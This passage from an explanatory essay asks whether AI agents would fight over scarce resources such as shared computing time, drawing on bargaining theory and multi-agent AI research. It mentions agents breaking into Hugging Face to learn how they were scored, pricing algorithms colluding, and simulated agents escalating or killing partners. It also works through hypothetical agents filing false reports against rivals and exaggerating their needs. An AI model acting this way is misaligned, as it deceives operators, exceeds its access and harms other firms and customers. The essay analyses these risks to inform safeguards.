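Promises also fail when power is about to shift. Suppose $100 arrives each year for five years, a war costs each side $20, and the winner keeps all the money still to come. A's chance of winning is 50% now but will jump to 90% after the first year. War now is worth $230 to each side, less than the $250 each would get from an even split every year. But from the second year on, B could expect only $20 from a war (10% of $400, minus the $20 cost), so A would not need to give B more than that over the remaining four years. Even if A gave B the whole first year's $100, B would end up with only $120, so B does better to fight now. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war in this way, including wars that begin because striking first gives an advantage.

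Fearon's remaining reason is that some goods can't be divided, such as a throne that two princes claim. He found this less convincing, because the parties can usually take turns, draw lots or pay compensation. Mafia families, for example, have shared out construction contracts by lottery. If the $100 were a single object, a coin toss would be worth $50 to each party. But the loser would have nothing, and war would still be worth $30 to it. Powell therefore treats indivisible goods as another case of promises that nobody can enforce.

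### Would AI systems bargain better than people?

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton applied Fearon's account to artificial general intelligences, AI systems about as broadly capable as people or more so. Such systems might be able to prove things that people can only assert. Each could let a copy of its rival inspect a copy of itself, and the copies would report back only what the bargain required. In the $100 example, a strong A could then prove its strength without revealing its plans, and B would offer $50. A system might also make a treaty self-enforcing by building a successor designed to follow it.

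Lewis Hammond and colleagues give more reasons for optimism in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. An AI system could commit to erasing what it learned during a negotiation, whereas people can't forget on demand. It might also judge its chances in a fight more accurately than people do. Two agents built on the same model might hold back because each expects the other to make the same choice.

None of this guarantees peace, because AI systems may learn to do serious damage before they learn to inspect each other or make binding commitments. Clifton also points out that a system in a close race might not have time to make itself more transparent, and that checking a complex system's intentions could take too much computation.

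A greater ability to make binding commitments could even increase conflict. If each party to the $100 bargain commits to accepting no less than $60 before either learns what the other has done, their demands add up to $120 and they fight, although both would have preferred an even split. Binding commitments also make threats more believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee that paying will restore the victim's data.

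Training can also narrow the range of acceptable deals. Clifton notes that choosing agents for how well they do relative to their opponents could reward spite. In the $100 example, an agent that counts each dollar its rival gets as a loss of 50 cents would need at least about $43 to accept a deal, instead of $30. An agent that cares only about its lead over its rival would need $50, so two such agents could agree only on an even split. A firm that trains its agents to beat a competitor's agents, and not just to earn money, may therefore make them harder to bargain with.

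Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even when the scenario began neutrally and they had peaceful options. Their summary includes no comparison between scarce and plentiful resources, so the result concerns escalation in general rather than the effect of scarcity.

The closest experiment to a shared pool of computing time involves bidding. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for parts of one fixed resource. Each agent's share of the resource equalled its share of the total bids. In the two-agent version, an agent that bid *x*<sub>1</sub> against a rival's *x*<sub>2</sub> earned:

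$$\frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2}-x_1$$

If two agents both bid 0.5, each gets half of the resource and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. When the prompt told agents to think only of the current round, they settled on the higher bid. They moved to low bids when the prompt described a ten-round game, explained that lower bids would help everyone, and suggested punishing a rival that took advantage. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total of all bids did not reach the cooperative result.

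That is moderate evidence that agents can find a deal when they see what each rival does. But the prompt largely specified which deal to look for. The savings also came at the expense of the resource's seller, and no agent could harm another.

### What AI systems and their owners compete for

Most competition for the inputs to AI takes place between companies, not between the AI systems they run.

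| Resource | Main competitors | How they divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI developers, cloud companies and governments | Advance orders, prices, manufacturers' allocations and export controls |
| Memory | Data centres and makers of phones and computers | Supply contracts and prices |
| Electricity | Data centres, other industries and households | Queues for grid connections, power contracts and regulated prices |
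| Shared computing time | Firms, research teams and their agents | Reservations, prices, quotas and priority rules |
| Customers | Firms and the agents that sell for them | Price, quality and competition law |

These arrangements differ from Gathering because someone has the authority to settle who gets what. A firm that loses a chip order can sue, offer more or wait. Governments can also create a shortage for a rival without attacking it. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

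An AI agent mostly encounters scarcity as a limit on its own account, and requests above that limit fail or wait. Computing time is unusually easy to divide because an operator can allocate it by the second.

Shared computers do allow one kind of removal, however. Many scheduling programs stop a low-priority job to make room for a more urgent one. Cloud companies also sell cheap capacity that they can take back at short notice. An agent that exaggerated the urgency of its work could push out a rival's job without breaking into the system.

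Agents could also block each other by making too many requests. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* suggests that agents in a large group might learn to get ahead of others by flooding the channels the group uses to take turns. Hoarding and flooding can start as overuse, but they become attacks if an agent uses them to keep a rival out.

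### Has it happened yet?

There appears to be no well-documented public case of deployed learned agents attacking each other over a scarce resource. This is only weak evidence that such conflict is unlikely, because companies may not publish these incidents and there had been few opportunities for them by early 2025, when Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare.

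The nearest real example is software that criminals install on other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Some of it shuts down rival mining software to get the processor to itself. Removing a rival frees processing time immediately, and there is no authority the criminals would accept to divide the machine between them. Since people wrote the attack into the programs, the example shows that computing time can be worth fighting over, but not that an agent would learn to fight for it.

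When learning algorithms have competed for customers, one well-studied result was too much cooperation. Many German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues describe, profit margins then rose by 9% in markets with competitors and by 28% in markets with two stations. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut each other, at drivers' expense.

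Automated competition can also cause harm that nobody planned. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading gave people time to react.

AI agents can carry out a serious attack for reasons unrelated to scarcity. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their main motive as learning how they were scored.

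### Conditions that would raise the risk

The table lists five conditions that should make competition more likely to escalate, with the kind of evidence behind each.

| Condition | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can remove a rival and gains by doing so | Simulation and human evidence | Gathering's agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful. Rising oil prices escalated wars mainly where rebels could reach the oil. |
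| Continued operation depends on the resource | Simulation, but weak | Some starving language-model agents killed their partners, without a matching test of well-fed ones. Agents sharing a lake became more willing to vote for expulsion as fish ran short. |
| The shortage is sudden | Human evidence, disputed | African civil wars became more likely after a loss of farm income in some analyses of rainfall, but not in others. |
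| Nobody can enforce a deal | Human evidence, mostly case histories | Turkish fishers fought less once they had a rota that they could police themselves. |
| Striking first helps | Argument only | Fearon's model predicts it, but he doubted that it often causes war by itself. |

Some conditions matter more than others. A sudden shortage matters much less if an agent gains nothing by removing a rival. Enforcement can also offset several of the other conditions, since a reliable penalty lowers the value of attacking whether the shortage is sudden or slow.

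### Four firms and one pool of computing time

Suppose four firms' agents share a pool that supplies 160 machine-hours a day. Each firm can use 40 hours, so there is enough for everyone. An equipment failure then cuts the pool to 100 hours, and the operator gives each firm 25. These numbers are invented.

An agent can get a rival suspended for a day by filing a false report that the rival is misusing the system. Preparing the report takes five hours of computing time. The operator divides a suspended firm's hours among the other three.

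| Pool's daily supply | Each firm's share | Share with one rival suspended | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 40 | 40 | −5 |
| 100 hours | 25 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 40 hours | 10 | 13.3 | −1.7 |

As in the harvester model, an attack benefits the attacker only at intermediate supplies, here between 60 and 140 hours. Within that range, a small amount of enforcement is enough to remove the benefit. For example, if an agent caught making a false report is denied access for a week, it loses 175 hours at the 100-hour supply, so a 2% chance of being caught makes the attack a net loss on average.

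The operator could also remove the attacker's gain without catching anyone, by treating a suspended firm's hours as a loan. The other firms could use the hours now but would have to return them to the suspended firm later. The attacker would gain nothing in the end and would still have paid for the report.

Exaggerated claims of need may become a problem before false reports do, because exaggerating is easier than sabotage. Suppose the operator divides the hours in proportion to how much each firm's agent says it needs. If one agent claims 80 hours and the others truthfully claim 40, it gets 40 and they get 20 each. If all of them claim 80, they are back to 25 each, and the operator no longer knows who needs what. Charging for hours, as in the bidding experiment, makes exaggeration expensive but favours the richest firm. None of these rules prevents the kind of overload that Johnson found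 when agents choose for themselves when to use a resource with few places.

Now suppose each firm needs at least 30 hours every day or it closes for good. If the four firms divided 100 hours equally, all of them would close. Suspending one rival for a day would close that firm and leave enough hours for the other three, both that day and afterward. The threat of losing access for a week would no longer deter a firm that is about to close anyway.

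The operator could instead draw lots, give three firms at least 30 hours each, and require them to compensate the fourth. Each firm would have a 75% chance of surviving, compared with no chance under equal division. A state that lost such a draw would have a reason to reject it and fight, but the operator can enforce the result because no agent can run without the operator's permission. A reserve of 20 hours a day would be better, because all four firms could then stay open.

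A sudden failure would be worse than a gradual one mainly because it would leave the agents little time to bargain. A rationing rule written into the firms' contracts beforehand would remove much of that problem. Without one, the agents would have to negotiate during the shortage, each uncertain how long the others could hold out.

If a suspended agent can't file reports, an agent could also protect itself from a rival by reporting it first. Two agents that each expect a false report from the other might then both file one early, even if neither needs the other's hours. The operator could reduce this danger by holding every report for an hour and letting the accused firm answer before suspending its agent. The delay would also give people time to notice if several agents began accusing each other within seconds.

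When an operator keeps records, checks complaints and controls access, AI systems seem much more likely to exaggerate their claims or try to jump the queue than to sabotage each other. This is an inference from incentives, because no experiment has yet combined shortage, rules like these and ways for agents to harm each other.

The risk would be higher if the firms could not trust the operator to apply the agreed rule fairly. Some cloud companies develop AI themselves, so the operator might have its own agent, a fifth, competing for the same hours. It could favour that agent when dividing the pool, and the other firms would then depend on contracts and courts to hold it to the rule. The courts may not have clear answers, since Hammond and colleagues describe the law on who is accountable for harm by AI agents as underdeveloped. If the machines were spread across countries with no common court,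 the firms would be more like Fearon's states, because there could be a deal that suited all of them but nobody to enforce it.
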